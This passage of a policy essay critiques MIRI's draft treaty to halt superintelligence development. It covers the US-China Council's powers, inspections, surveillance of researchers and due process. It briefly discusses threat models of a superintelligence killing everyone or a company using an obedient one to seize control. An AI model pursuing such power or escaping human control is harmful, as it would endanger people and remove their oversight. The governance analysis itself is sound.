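| Who bears the harm | People at the site and its users, and many more if war follows | The developer, its staff and customers, or everyone if a dangerous model gets through |

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes an Executive Council of the United States and China that could veto inspections and amend the treaty without other members' consent. Other members could suggest amendments, but the Council could ignore them. An amendment would take effect once the Council's members agreed, so a country could be bound by terms its parliament never ratified.

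The Non-Proliferation Treaty also gives certain states special powers, but its amendment rules are much stricter. A majority of all parties, including the five recognised nuclear powers, must approve an amendment, which then binds only the states that ratify it. This makes the treaty almost impossible to change, which is presumably why MIRI avoided the same rule for a technology that changes every few months. As a compromise, the Council could be allowed to change technical thresholds quickly, with a wider vote required for any expansion of the right to use force.

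The draft would also share information unequally. It gives the United States and China everything the treaty's inspectorate learns, unfiltered. A Brazilian company that wanted to train a medium-sized model would have to show its code and data to inspectors from two countries whose companies might be its competitors. The draft forbids those inspectors to remove storage devices, but they would still remember what they had seen. Intelligence agencies and armed forces could get less intrusive inspections for sensitive sites. MIRI concedes that different treatment could damage the agreement if members thought it unfair.

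MIRI defends the small Council on the practical grounds that the United States and China lead in AI, no cap would work without them, and the treaty can adapt faster if fewer states have to agree. Other powerful states could join the Council later. This is a reasonable account of what the two governments might accept, but it gives a country such as India or South Africa little reason to see the Council's decisions as legitimate. The public in both India and South Africa prefers international rules on AI, but under this draft neither government would have a vote at first.

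MIRI's draft is fairer than the Non-Proliferation Treaty in one respect, because its cap would apply to American and Chinese developers as much as to anyone, whereas the Non-Proliferation Treaty let five states keep their nuclear weapons and asked everyone else to do without. But countries could keep using models they had already trained, and MIRI counts between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ operations as of mid-2025. Countries without such models couldn't train their own. They could use any that developers have published, but for the rest they would depend on foreign companies for as long as the treaty lasted, which MIRI thinks could be decades.

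The Council's authority might extend beyond the states that consented to it. Taiwan, for example, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and the Council could limit how many are produced each year. MIRI hopes Taiwan would follow the treaty without signing it, as it already accepts nuclear inspections without being a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But China, which claims Taiwan as its territory, would then have a veto over the rules for the island's most important industry, so the Taiwanese government would have an obvious reason to distrust the Council's decisions.

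States that never joined have an even stronger complaint. MIRI argues that a treaty on superintelligence can't tolerate exceptions the way the Non-Proliferation Treaty has, because a single outsider's superintelligence could kill everyone. If that is right, refusing to join can't exempt a state from the rule, just as a factory owner's refusal doesn't entitle him to poison a river that other people drink from. But a court can hear evidence about the river before anyone closes the factory, whereas the outsider would be attacked by states that wrote the rule without it, on the basis of evidence it might never see.

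Even a member state would get little due process under MIRI's draft agreement. MIRI modelled the dispute procedure partly on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which encourages states to take disputes to the International Court of Justice, but the draft's procedure ends with the Council. A panel of judges from uninvolved countries could hear both sides within days, and the Council could exclude the accused state and its accuser from the vote. These changes would slow decisions somewhat, though much less in an early investigation than in an emergency. A fund to compensate victims of mistaken strikes would cause no delay.

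### Foreigners without a vote

Licensing by a national government has a democratic weakness of its own, because the government answers only to its own citizens. Americans are about 4 per cent of the world's population. Suppose a new model would bring benefits worth 100, of which 60 would go to Americans, and would cause expected harm of 500, spread evenly across the world's population. Americans would suffer 20 of that harm, so they would gain 40 overall. An American agency that faithfully served American voters would therefore approve the model, even though everyone else would lose a total of 440.

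The problem is smaller for the worst dangers. If the expected harm were 5,000, Americans would bear 200 of it, far more than their gain, and the agency should refuse the model for their sake alone. But a government that believed another country would build the same model anyway might ignore this harm, since it would expect its restraint to save nobody. A treaty addresses both problems in principle by letting the countries that share the harm take part in the decision. MIRI's draft would do this only partly, because most of those countries would have no vote on its Council.

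Foreigners can also lose access to AI through another country's domestic rules. The June 2026 order against Anthropic targeted foreign nationals, who had no vote in American elections and no part in the decision. The EU can set its own conditions for AI sold there, but a small country that depends on foreign AI has much less leverage.

Having a vote doesn't guarantee influence either. Companies can shape the rules that apply to them, as the earlier cases of regulatory capture show. Lundgren and Tallberg also found that respondents with high incomes, university-level education and professional or managerial jobs favoured safety over innovation less strongly than other people. Legislators and senior regulators mostly come from that group, so policy might put less weight on safety than the public wants even if no company lobbied for it. The same group was more willing to give authority to governments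 rather than companies, which suggests support for regulation by law. A treaty wouldn't avoid industry influence, because the same companies could lobby the American government about how to vote on the Council.

### Watching researchers

MIRI's draft restricts research as well as training, so governments would have to monitor both researchers and chips. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers who had worked on restricted topics or were working on related ones, track their employment, and place auditors inside high-risk organisations. The researcher's own government could attend the interviews to prevent misconduct. Its presence would reassure some people, but it would intimidate a researcher who had something to report about that government.

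The number of people affected depends on how broadly governments monitor researchers. MIRI estimates that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences. Suppose governments monitored all 70,000 and 50 of them were secretly doing forbidden work. A system that flagged 80 per cent of the guilty and 1 per cent of the innocent would flag 40 guilty researchers and about 700 innocent ones. An interview could clear most of the innocent, but some might lose a job or a visa first, and the consequences could be much worse in a country without independent courts.

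The penalties would make such mistakes serious. The draft lets each member set its own penalties, provided they are proportionate and strong enough to deter. MIRI also suggests that states could consider treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity. To balance this, the draft protects whistleblowers from retaliation, voids contracts that would silence them, and requires members to offer them and their families asylum. A whistleblower in an authoritarian state would still have to get out of the country to accept asylum.

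Licensing also requires surveillance of data centres' customers and inside AI companies. But a licensing threshold of 10²⁶ operations would mainly affect a few large companies and their suppliers, while MIRI's limit of 16 H100s outside monitored sites would affect many universities and small companies. This difference comes more from how strict the limit is than from whether a treaty or a domestic law sets it. A government that kept lowering its licensing threshold to keep up with better algorithms would end up monitoring many of the same universities and small companies.

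### MIRI's reply on authoritarianism

MIRI accepts that governments could abuse a system that centralises chips, monitors training and tracks researchers, but argues that the present course carries a far greater risk of authoritarian rule. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its owners, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history, with little public oversight and perhaps no way to remove them. MIRI argues that a halt would give governments time to set up institutions to prevent this. It notes that the American government already conducts extensive surveillance, inspects nuclear sites and restricts nuclear research. It also argues that shared international control, narrow powers and transparency would reduce the danger of abuse.

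The comparison is fair to a point, because doing nothing could also endanger freedom if superintelligence is close. But it depends on somebody building a superintelligence that obeys them, and MIRI thinks nobody currently knows how to do that. MIRI considers the present course more likely to lead to extinction than to dictatorship. The reply is therefore most persuasive to readers who are more optimistic than MIRI about controlling AI, and some of those readers will also think that a careful licensing system could prevent a takeover by one company while restricting liberty less.

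The existing American powers are less reassuring than MIRI suggests. They show that a government can monitor people and suppress dangerous research, but not that officials will use those powers properly. American surveillance agencies have a long record of exceeding their powers. In the 1960s and 1970s, the FBI spied on civil rights leaders and opponents of the Vietnam War in the name of national security. Shared control would make it harder for either the United States or China to use the treaty to dominate the other, but it would do little to protect a scientist whom both governments considered a nuisance.

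Better safeguards could require governments to get a judge's approval before monitoring an individual, and an independent body could hear complaints and publish the number of people under surveillance. The powers could also expire unless national parliaments renewed them. MIRI's draft has a review conference every three years, but the powers continue whatever the conference concludes. An expiry date would give citizens more control. It would also give a state that wanted to resume training a convenient time to leave, and other states would have to prepare for that before each vote.
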